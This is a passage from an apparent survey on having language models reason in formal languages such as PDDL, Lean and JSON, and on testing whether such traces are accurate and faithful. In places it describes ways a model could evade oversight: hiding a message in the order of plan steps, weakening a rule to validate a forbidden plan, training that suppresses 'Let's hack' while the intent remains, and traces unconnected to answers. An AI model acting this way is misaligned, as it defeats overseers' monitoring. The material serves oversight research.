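Someone also has to translate the owner's rules into the planning language, and models do this unreliably. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a one-sentence rule to each of 200 planning problems, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The rules often halved the success rate, whether the models wrote plans or PDDL. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, the success rate fell by around 30%. Safety rules are often short additions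 like these, so a person should write the formal versions, or at least check them, before any agent plans under them.

Basic PDDL can state what must hold before an action and at the end of a plan, but it cannot directly state that the van must visit B before C. Linear temporal logic can express this ordering, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". PDDL3, a later version of PDDL, includes some similar constraints. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models did worse in PDDL3 than in ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors, and temporal logic was practical only for a puzzle with very simple actions. A person, rather than the model, could write a few rules in temporal logic and have a program test every plan against them, provided that people can read the formulas correctly.

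### What a valid plan leaves open

A plan is valid only relative to the action model, the preconditions and effects in the domain file. If `refuel` were missing the precondition about the tank, a plan in which the van buys fuel twice would be valid, and the van would leave B with 13 litres.

In 9 of the 106 problems in the *PDDLCoder* experiments, where a model wrote the rules, the planner found a plan that was valid under those rules but failed in the simulator. Without the second model to compare plans with the description, there were 28 such cases. A few may be due to a step that converts the plan into the simulator's format. Many of the failures involved a robot that moves rings between pegs. The rules often allowed it to move a ring that had another ring on top of it. The English description didn't forbid this, presumably because any person would take the restriction for granted. *On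 the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) points out that the more natural a description is, the more of this obvious information it leaves out.

A model that writes both the rules and the plan could also make a forbidden plan valid by weakening a rule. As with the trusted statement in Lean, a person should approve the domain file, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

Side effects are harder to deal with, because of how PDDL calculates the next state:

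next state = current state − facts the action removes + facts the action adds

In a planning language, an action changes only what its description lists, so omitting a side effect implies that it doesn't happen. The `unload` action records only that a parcel has moved from the van to C, so the validator can't distinguish handing it to the customer from leaving it in the rain. Similarly, Fox and Long note that a planner can't look for the shortest route unless the domain file tracks distance. An overseer can add the side effects they think of, but some goals are hard to express in any planning language. Howey and colleagues mention goals that are political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change.

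Finally, a valid plan doesn't show why the model chose it. Fox and Long quote McDermott's maxim for PDDL, "physics, not advice", meaning that the language should describe how the world works, not how to search for a plan. PDDL therefore has no place for reasons. The van could unload its three parcels in six valid orders, and a model could use its choice of order to pass on a hidden message. If a planner makes the choice, the overseer can rerun it, and the problem file can specify what to minimise, such as fuel. If a model writes the plan, its reasons can appear only in the accompanying English, if it wrote them down at all.

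Hierarchical task networks record somewhat more. They use written methods to divide a task into smaller tasks, and basic PDDL can't express this division. A trace in this form could show that `refuel b` is part of "get enough fuel for the loop", which is part of "deliver the parcels". The original PDDL included a notation for such hierarchies, but according to Fox and Long, the planners that used them differed too much for a standard to develop. An overseer can see from a hierarchy what each action is for, but not why the model chose one method over another.

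## Getting a model to use the language, and what it costs in accuracy

Language models reason in prose by default. A developer who wants typed steps or a PDDL plan can prompt the model for them, block every token that breaks the language's rules, train the model to write the language, or let it reason in English and translate the result. Some of these methods hardly reduce accuracy, but they tend to be the ones in which the model still does most of its reasoning in English.

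### Instructions and examples

The easiest method is to describe the language in the prompt and show a few traces written in it. This works with any model and needs no training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will write the language correctly. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to answer in JSON, a common notation for labelled data, or in a markup language (XML, Markdown or LaTeX). Only 55.7% of the answers had a valid format.

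When this method fails, a program rejects the trace, so an overseer can see the failure. Someone then has to read the trace as English or throw it away. Accepted traces can also contain reasoning in places the rules don't cover, as when Codex reasoned in Python comments.

Asking for a format can also make the answers worse. Lee and colleagues call this loss the format tax:

format tax = accuracy in free prose − accuracy in the required format

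One likely cause of the accuracy loss is that models write less when they answer in a structured format. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured answer was shorter 71% of the time. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured answer was much shorter or much longer. Most of the loss remained after adding examples or a full description of the format.

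### Grammar-constrained decoding

A developer can also enforce the format. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Grammar-constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the grammar to zero and scales up the rest:

`p_G(x_t | x_<t) = p(x_t | x_<t) · allowed(x_t) / Z_t`

Here `x_t` is the next token, `x_<t` is the text so far, and `p` is the model's own probability. `allowed` is 1 if the grammar permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. `Z_t` is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

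Suppose the model has written the van's last typed step up to `back_at_a: litres =`, and the grammar requires a number next. The model assigns 70% probability to `1`, 10% to `2` and 20% to words such as "about". `Z_t` is then 0.8, so `1` rises to 87.5% and `2` to 12.5%. The grammar has no rule that 6 − 5 is 1, so the wrong number gains in the same proportion as the right one.

The decoder checks only whether the next token is legal, so it can let the model start a phrase whose natural continuation is forbidden. In principle, it could sample complete legal outputs in proportion to the model's probabilities, but calculating this exactly isn't feasible. The method also needs access to the token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not give. For the Anthropic and xAI models in their tests, Lee and colleagues could enforce only JSON. The slowdown is now modest. Luv Verma (2026),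 in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing JSON slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

What the overseer gets is a trace that always parses, unless the model runs out of tokens before finishing it. A phrase like "disclaimer illusions" can't appear outside the fields meant for free text. But the overseer also loses a warning sign. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave arithmetic and simple puzzles to three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and compared requesting JSON with enforcing a JSON object that had room only for the answer. The published rates work out as follows:

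| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid format, right answer | 7.7% | About 0% |
| Invalid format, wrong answer | 30.8% | About 0% |

Enforcement turned nearly all the failures that a program could detect into undetectable wrong answers, without increasing the number of usable right answers. A system can retry when a trace doesn't parse, but a wrong answer in a well-formed trace won't trigger a retry.

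In another of Ray's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to fill in a calendar entry. Its JSON was always valid, whether or not the decoder enforced the format, but enforcement reduced its accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the length of the meeting was wrong. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model entered 180, which a calendar program would have accepted. The errors are so uniform that they look more like a quirk in how this model and decoder handle one number field than a general loss of reasoning.

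A designer can restore some of the warning by giving the model a valid way to report failure. If the van's grammar allows `litres = unknown`, a model that has lost track of the fuel can write that instead of inventing a number, though it may still invent one.

### Whether the request or the decoder does the damage

Researchers disagree about how much of the format tax comes from asking for the format and how much from enforcing it. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without constraining the decoder to the format, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. In the six open models, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and the constraint by 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

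Closed models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were slightly more accurate on average with a required format than without one, though GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points from being asked to use one. The accuracy loss from simple formats is therefore avoidable, but nobody outside the companies knows which part of the training removed it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and also blame the prompt more than the decoder. They prove that once the model has finished reasoning, blocking tokens in the final answer can't make the right answer less likely:

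`P_G(right answer | question, trace) = P(right answer | question, trace) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T) ≥ P(right answer | question, trace)`

`T` is the number of tokens in the right answer, and each `Z` is the share of the probability that falls on permitted tokens at one of those positions, as in the masking formula. No `Z` is greater than 1, so dividing by them can't lower the result. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the right answer and that the trace is the same with and without the constraint.

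The assumption about the trace fails when the grammar applies to the reasoning itself, which is the case that matters for formal traces. Suppose a model starts the van problem with an English sentence 60% of the time and gets the right answer in 90% of those cases. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a typed step and gets the right answer in half of those cases. Overall, it is right 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). If a grammar permits only typed steps, the model always starts with one and is right 50% of the time. The grammar makes correct typed traces more likely, but it rules out the correct English traces, which were more common.

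The grammar would help if the numbers were different. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect on reasoning can't be determined in general. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy usually rose, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on competition problems.

Verma found the reverse of Lee and colleagues' result, using 200 school mathematics problems and five runs per condition. Asking for JSON raised accuracy in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and lowered it by 3.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b (a noisier figure) and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

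Qwen3-8B appears in all three studies, each time with its thinking mode off. Its results for JSON on mathematics problems are a good illustration of how much the method matters:

| Study | Problems | Change from requesting JSON | Further change from enforcing it | Treatment of invalid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition | −9.1 points | −6.5 points | Counted as right if the answer was right |
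| Nguyen and colleagues | School | Not measured separately | +34.2 points | Counted as wrong |
| Verma | School | +4.2 points | −1.2 points | Not stated |

Scoring explains most of the gain in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Without enforcement, only 62.6% of the model's outputs parsed, and the researchers rejected even correct JSON if the model had put it inside a code block. Enforcement made those answers parseable. Such strict scoring is right for a system whose output goes straight into a program, but it can't show whether the model reasoned worse. Lee and colleagues' scoring suits that question better.

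Verma's largest effect comes from a single model, and the chapter doesn't print the JSON schema, which lists the fields the output must contain. If the schema put the answer before the working, that would easily explain the loss in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' schema puts a reasoning field first, and with it Llama 3 8B solved 71.8% of school problems, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.2% in Verma's test. But Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% with Verma's schema, which would be surprising if the schema left no room for working.

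Lee and colleagues' 1.6 points is also an average over very different cases. For JSON on mathematics, the combination closest to Verma's, their results for the open models work out to a loss of 6.6 points from the request and 4.3 from the decoder. The decoder's effect ranges from a slight gain to a loss of 10.9 points. The details of a grammar can matter too. Their XML grammar doesn't allow the characters `<` and `>` inside the reasoning, so a model can't write an inequality in the usual way, which may have increased the loss from the decoder in XML.

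Lee and colleagues tested more models and tasks, so for a typical open model, asking for the format in the prompt probably lowers accuracy more than enforcing it in the decoder. But for some models, enforcement can be far more damaging. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, but only 2.7 when the prompt asked for it. Under enforcement, it filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Developers can't rely on either average and have to test the model and grammar they plan to use.

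### From JSON to formal languages

All these experiments used JSON or markup, so applying their results to Lean or PDDL is an inference. In Lee and colleagues' formats, the reasoning field contains ordinary prose, so the models still reasoned in English. A Lean proof or a PDDL plan replaces that prose. The large gap between prose and Lean scores on textbook exercises suggests that this could reduce accuracy much more. But a formal grammar can also prevent errors, which is why Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code.

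The closest evidence comes from *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which had models translate the FOLIO puzzles into first-order logic for the prover Prover9. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote freely, with a chain of thought, 57.1% of its translations compiled and 32.0% were right. With the grammar enforced, 86.2% compiled and 39.4% were right. Here the constraint raised accuracy because misplaced symbols had been spoiling many translations. But the share of translations that compiled and were wrong also rose, from 25.1% to 46.8%, much as in Ray's experiment.

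A grammar is unlikely to help as much with Lean. It can require balanced brackets, but it would still allow calls to lemmas that don't exist, and trouble with the library was the most common problem in failed Lean proofs.

### Grammars that leave no room for working

The grammar in the FOLIO test let models reason in comments. Banerjee and colleagues also prove a result about grammars that leave no room for reasoning. Suppose the van has a map of many towns joined by one-way roads, and the question is whether it can get from A to Z. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single pass through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, but the number of roads the van might have to follow grows with the map.

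A model restricted to a finite set of possible outputs can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which contains whatever fixed-depth circuits can compute with polynomially many threshold gates. Finding out whether a route exists is almost certainly outside this class, because otherwise TC⁰ would equal NL, a class that contains TC⁰ and that most theorists believe is larger. A model that can write intermediate steps doesn't have this limit. For any step-by-step procedure a computer can follow, some fixed-depth model can carry it out by writing one token per step.

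The remedy is to add a part for working to the grammar:

permitted output = working, then answer

Banerjee and colleagues prove that this restores the lost power. In their construction, the working is a string of symbols from a small fixed set rather than English, and each symbol records one step of an idealised computer. So a rigid notation can be enough for reasoning in principle. The proof shows only that a suitable model exists, not that an ordinary trained model would use the space well.

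Python, Lean and PDDL allow unlimited outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, though its practical lesson probably does. A Python program or a typed trace has room for intermediate results, such as the 9 litres in the tank on leaving B, but a bare PDDL plan doesn't. By the time the model writes `refuel b`, it must already have computed that the van should refuel, because the plan has no place to try alternatives. Writing the state after each action lets the model track the fuel but still leaves little room for search.

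Banerjee and colleagues turned the idea into a decoding method. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as `<<`, and the decoder then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. The model can switch back and forth any number of times. On word problems whose answers are formulas, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 38% right with this method. It got 29% right with the grammar enforced throughout and also 29% when writing freely, partly because 18% of the free answers had syntax errors. On the FOLIO test, the method raised Llama's score further, from 39.4% to 46.3%. The formal passages usually parse, but an overseer still has to read the English between them. With this method, 94% of Qwen's formulas were valid and 85.7% of Llama's translations compiled.

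### Fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model on examples in the language until the model uses it without being forced to. This can take relatively few examples. Jiang and colleagues used about 6,900 solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter model in Z3 and about 6,300 for the CSP format. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Leng and colleagues' model was on average about as accurate in semi-structured traces as in prose.

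A model trained on examples of the language usually keeps to it, without the distortions that a constrained decoder introduces. The developer can also run a checker over the examples and train only on those that pass. But the model learns to write traces that look like the examples. If a stronger model wrote the examples, they reflect how that model set out its solutions, and the trained model may reach its answers in some other way. The better the model imitates the examples, the harder this is for an overseer to notice, because the traces look right whether or not the model relied on them.

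### Reinforcement learning with a format reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward the model for keeping to the language as well as for right answers. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) did this with Prolog, a programming language in which the user writes facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on examples. Models whose reward favoured correct answers reasoned in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation, while those whose reward favoured well-structured programs wrote the whole argument in Prolog and got fewer answers right.

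Both kinds of model "use Prolog" and produce code that runs. To audit the reasoning, an overseer needs to know which reward the developer chose, and should be suspicious if accuracy didn't drop at all.

A format reward also weakens one reason to trust reasoning traces, which is that nobody grades them. If the language doesn't allow a sentence like "Let's hack", the model loses reward for writing it, even though the reward doesn't target what the sentence means. Training then makes the sentence rarer whether or not the model still intends to hack.

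### Reasoning in English, then translating

The safest way to keep accuracy is to let the model solve the problem in prose and then put the result into the required format. Lee and colleagues did this with two separate requests, mentioning the format only in the second. This was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Ray found the same pattern in a smaller test. Four small models got 26.8% of answers right when the decoder enforced an answer-only format from the start, and 40.7% when they reasoned first.

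Switching on a model's thinking mode has a similar effect, because the model thinks before it writes the formatted answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The format hardly affected the thinking. At most 3% of the sentences in it mentioned formats, and its length depended on the difficulty of the question, not on the format.

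Having a model reason in English and then translate its reasoning into a formal language is good for accuracy but weak for oversight, because the checker verifies only the translation. If a reasoning model reportedly loses no accuracy when asked to reason in a formal language, it may still have been reasoning in English.

### Languages that are rare in training data

Models may be worse at some languages because they have seen little of them. Beiser and colleagues suspected this in their comparison of solver languages. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-5.4 nano, whose performance collapsed when the decoder enforced XML or LaTeX, but not when it enforced JSON. They think the model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON. A typed language that a developer has just designed is at an even greater disadvantage, because it doesn't appear in the training data.

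Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, tested an extreme case. They added 64 meaningless symbols to the vocabularies of three small models and trained the models to reason in them, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. A trace could contain up to 128 symbols, and the decoder blocked everything else until the trace ended. The training had three parts:

1. The model sees a question, an English chain of thought, a string of symbols (random at first) and the answer. While producing the answer, it can use the question and the symbols but not the English. Anything useful in the English has to pass through the model's internal state at the symbols.
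2. The model writes symbols from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. The researchers repeated these first two parts three times.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards symbol strings that lead to good answers, with another language model as the judge.

After this training, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8% of a set of competition problems, compared with 92.6% for the same model trained to reason in English. The symbol version used an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer, while the English version used 1,671. The symbol version did slightly better at following instructions and at answering questions that combine several facts.

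English is therefore not essential to performance, at least on problems like these. But the model didn't need much of a trace to solve them, since a version trained to answer without reasoning solved 85.8%. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the order mattered, but most answers were still correct. The loss also seems small on the harder AIME 2025 problems, with 24.4% for symbols and 25.6% for English. However, the symbol version wrote 3,438 tokens per problem there, of which at most 128 could be symbols. The rest was ordinary text, in which the model could reason in English.

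Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, leaving the model at 82.0%, slightly below where it started. The full recipe used 600,000 examples and a million episodes of reinforcement learning. A developer can thus teach a model a language that was completely absent from its original training data, but this may take a lot of training. Lean might be harder to learn than the invented symbols because its rules are fixed, whereas the model could use the symbols in whatever way helped.

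That freedom also prevents a program from checking the reasoning. A program can confirm that a trace contains only the 64 symbols, but no rule gives them a meaning, so this isn't a formal language in the sense used here. A trace for the van might read "F BB C F", and nobody could tell which part gave the fuel level. In a blog post about the work, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo acknowledge that they can't yet monitor such traces in terms people understand. They suggest using English wherever people need to read the reasoning.

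### How to make a fair comparison

Many of the conflicting results above come from differences in prompts, schemas, scoring and training. Someone choosing a language for a particular system can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. **Use the same model and the same training effort.** If one copy of the model trains on formal traces, another should train on prose, with the same questions, the same number of examples and the same amount of reinforcement learning. The examples should also come from the same source. Comparing a trained formal model with an untrained prose model measures the training as much as the language.

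2. **Run the same questions in four conditions.** These are free prose, the formal language on request, the formal language with the grammar enforced, and prose followed by translation. The prompts for the requested and enforced conditions should be identical, so that any difference between them comes from the decoder. The grammar should leave room for working before the answer.

3. **Set the same hard limit on tokens.** The limit should cover everything the model writes, including English thinking, failed attempts and the translation. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on school mathematics with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. A less obvious case of the same problem almost spoiled the JSON experiment, when thinking mode was on by mistake and cut-off answers produced an apparent format tax of 27 points. Asking the model to be brief isn't enough, since Qwen3-8B used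 433 thinking tokens on average when asked for 256. Because formal notation can be long, it is worth repeating the test with a larger limit to see whether the gap closes.

4. **Count unparseable and wrong traces separately.** Each output is right, well-formed but wrong, unparseable, or cut off by the limit. For unparseable outputs, the tester should also record whether the answer was right, since better syntax could rescue those. For oversight, the most important number is the share of traces that pass the checker and are wrong. The rule for finding the answer in the text has to stay the same as well. Verma scored one fixed set of outputs with three such rules and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%.

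5. **Report every model and type of task, including gains.** Ray's formula for the constraint tax records an improvement as zero, which would bias an average towards harm. An average can also hide a loss like Llama's 25 points, which matters a great deal to anyone who is about to deploy Llama.

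## Testing whether the trace states the right problem and produced the answer

A checker can test whether a trace follows the rules of its language, but it can't compare the trace with the question, which is in English, or with the computation inside the model. A trace that passes can therefore still fail in two ways, which need different tests. It can describe the wrong problem, which is a failure of translation fidelity, or it can have had no influence on the answer, which is a failure of faithfulness.

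### A van that runs out of fuel

Suppose the model makes one slip in the PDDL problem file and copies the fuel for the road from C to A as 2 litres instead of 5:

`(= (needs c a) 2)`

The loop now seems to need 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 litres, exactly a full tank. The model submits a plan without refuelling, and the validator computes fuel levels of 9, 5, 2 and 0 and accepts it. The real van leaves C with 2 litres and runs out two fifths of the way home.

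The same error would go undetected in Python or Z3. Lean would accept a proof that one tank is enough, because its kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written. The typed steps make the error slightly easier to catch, because each number comes with a quotation. A checker could compare the value 2 with "C to A takes 5" and reject the step. This comparison catches miscopied numbers but not misreadings, such as treating the one-way roads as two-way.

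If the model had copied 5 as 7 instead, no plan would exist and a planner would report a failure. In the scheduling experiments by Amonkar and colleagues, models could try again when their program crashed or found no plan, but not when it produced a wrong plan. Such failures therefore tend to reveal mistakes that make a problem impossible, but not those that make it easier.

### How often models mistranslate

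Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The best system was a GPT-5.2 agent that could compile and revise its drafts. 87.2% of its translations compiled, but only 57.7% were accepted. Three people then read the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed by majority vote that 54 were wrong. The agent had therefore turned about 24% of the textbook statements into Lean that compiled but had a different meaning.

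Compiler feedback was partly responsible for the mistranslations, because a model can get rid of an error message by changing what the theorem claims. Feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in statements that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the translations that made up that gain.

Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, got better results with DeepSeek V4-Pro on 186 undergraduate problems. On the first attempt, 111 translations compiled, of which 16 had the wrong meaning. With compiler feedback, 141 compiled, of which 10 had the wrong meaning. In two of those 10, the mistake was in the benchmark's reference translation. One problem asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never an integer, but in the reference every term of the sum is the same. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar mistakes in another benchmark, including 16 problems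 that nobody could prove as stated.

*Magenta* (2026) reports a much higher error rate, with a DeepSeek model rejecting 67% of the Lean statements that had compiled. Such figures depend heavily on the judge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human reviewers overruled about a fifth of the rejections they examined.

The newest models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, giving each model one attempt at each of the 227 statements. GPT-5.2, which judged the translations, accepted 83% of those from each model, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. Two models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, then took a closer look at the 54 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and found only 4 real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 had written some of these translations itself, but on earlier translations the review had agreed with human readers about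 as well as the readers agreed with each other. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations this way, so the true number of errors is probably somewhat higher than 4.

Descriptions of what a program should do seem harder to formalize than textbook theorems, which are short. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models translate 581 programming problems into specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and the other frontier models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the newest models' results on textbook theorems may not carry over to this kind of task.

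### Translating back into English

One way to look for mistakes is to translate the formal version back into English and compare the result with the question. In the van example, the back-translation would give 2 litres for the road from C to A, and a reader would see that the question gives 5.

The model that translates back into English shouldn't see the question, or it may write what it expects to find. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *claimcheck* on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version, many with a deliberate mistake. In one, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. One model described the formal version in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compared that description with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of mistakes the system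 caught was 6 to 9 percentage points lower.

The pairs included 182 faulty ones in Dafny, a language for verified programs. All 182 passed Dafny's verifier, but back-translation caught 94.5% of them. In Lean, back-translation caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a model that compared the requirement directly with the Lean code caught 95.9%. Amster and colleagues report a higher overall score for back-translation in Lean because it approved more of the correct statements (about 87%, compared with roughly 70% for the direct comparison). The direct comparison was better in Lean for an overseer who worries more about missed mistakes than about false alarms.

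A strong judge may not need back-translation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91% and 95% when it compared the two versions directly, and adding back-translation changed its scores very little.

The back-translation can also introduce its own mistakes. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that it can hide an error in the formal version, so the English looks right when the formula is wrong. This could easily happen with a formula that differs only slightly from the usual one.

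### Comparing two translations

A solver can compare two formal versions more reliably than a model can compare two English texts. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English, and into logic again. The solver Z3 then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the formulas were equivalent for 45% of the traffic rules at first and 85% after the system located and repaired faulty steps.

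This test would miss the mistake about the van. The 2 litres in the first formal version would carry over into the English made from it, and then into the second formal version. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect an error that both formal versions share. A small language model compared the original rules with their back-translations and found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed. This measure is noisy, but passing the test clearly doesn't guarantee that a rule has kept its meaning.

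It is safer to make the second translation directly from the question, preferably with a different model. Two models are unlikely to miscopy the same number, but they may well misread the same ambiguous sentence. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a set of Chinese logic problems, used independent translations by two models and human review, but still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

The comparison has to cover the formulas as well as the answers. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing an inequality changes the meaning of a formula but not the solver's verdict. Similarly, if one version of the van problem lists 5 litres for the last road and another lists 4, both lead to the plan with one purchase.

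For theorems, equivalence can be too easy to prove. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and any two true statements do. `4 + 3 + 5 > 9` and `4 + 3 + 6 > 9` are both true, so Lean can prove them equivalent even though one has the wrong number. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out that stronger provers make this worse because they can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent. With some prompts, a language model proved about two in five mismatched pairs equivalent. Li and colleagues instead require a chain of permitted steps that turns one statement into the other. The Texas rules mostly avoid the problem because logic alone can't settle, for example, whether a driver has signalled.

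### Trying known cases

An overseer can also test a formal version on cases with known outcomes. Someone who knows that the van can't complete the loop on one tank can submit the plan without refuelling. If the validator accepts it, the file must contain a mistake. Submitting the plan with refuelling wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that plan is valid with either number.

A good set of cases includes some that the formal version should accept and some that it should reject. Agarwal and colleagues used valid and invalid inputs, and right and wrong outputs. In one of their examples, the task is to find the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list. A specification that only requires the number to be at the reported position accepts every right output, but it also accepts the second or third occurrence. Many of their cases came from a programming competition in which people design inputs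 to break each other's programs. Those cases exposed mistakes that the competition's official tests had missed, and the measured success rate fell as the researchers added cases. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the cases revealed.

This method depends on somebody thinking of the right case. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements started at Google DeepMind, partly avoids this limitation by having automated provers try to prove and disprove its statements. If a prover quickly settles a famous open problem, the Lean translation is usually wrong. Contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations so far. Sometimes the original question was at fault. For example, attempts to write one of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean revealed that it was missing several conditions.

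The collection also includes statements that other people wrote and reviewed before any model tried to prove them. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used one of these statements, with only technical changes. This works well when the same problem comes up more than once, because a model that doesn't write the statement can't mistranslate it.

### Valid traces and correct answers

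Even when a trace is valid and states the right problem, the model might have got its answer some other way. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied the connection between trace and answer in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each model had to write a trace in the style of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving its path.

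A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. At each step, it picks the cell with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The traces have a `create` line for each cell that joins the list and a `close` line for each cell that A\* has explored. The researchers' checker replayed these lines and rejected a trace for any illegal move, such as exploring a wall. It also rejected a trace whose search led to a different path from the one the model gave.

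Some models trained on correct traces. For others, the researchers swapped the traces among the mazes, so that each maze came with the right path but with a search through some other maze. Each model in the table trained on 500,000 examples, and the test mazes were new ones of the same kind:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes solved | Valid traces among the solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
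| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces solved at least as many mazes as the others, even though none of their traces was valid. Writing a trace made a large difference on mazes without loops, so the extra text evidently helped, but it can't have done so by carrying out the search it appears to describe.

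Correct answers from the models trained on correct traces were also less likely to have valid traces as the mazes got harder. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training examples, 87.9% of correct answers had a valid trace on mazes of the usual difficulty, but only 51.8% did on the hardest ones. Reinforcement learning on the random-wall mazes raised the share solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses the same kind of experiment, finds the drop unsurprising because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer.

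An overseer who accepted only valid traces from the random-wall model would therefore discard more than half of its correct answers. Leng and colleagues' arithmetic audit also rejected many traces whose answers were right.

Validity isn't the same as faithfulness, however. One illegal step makes a trace of several thousand tokens invalid, even if the model used everything else in it, and a valid trace may have had no effect on the answer. The strongest evidence here comes from the swapped traces, which show that a model can learn to benefit from a formal trace without using its meaning. But no developer would train a model that way on purpose, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do this.

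Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on traces for safety monitoring is unwise and recommend checking the solutions instead. Korbak and colleagues had argued that on hard tasks a model must use its trace as working memory. The maze models seem to have needed the trace, but a reader who took it at face value would have learned nothing about how they found the path, which is a problem for that argument.

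### Answers that settle early

Researchers can look for where the answer stops changing in an ordinary reasoning model's trace. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted traces after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

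The 32% figure depends on the mix of tasks. Not counting brief changes that the model soon reversed, the answer never changed on 99% of questions about which software tool to use, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of mathematics problems. On harder tests, including the AIME 2026 competition, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

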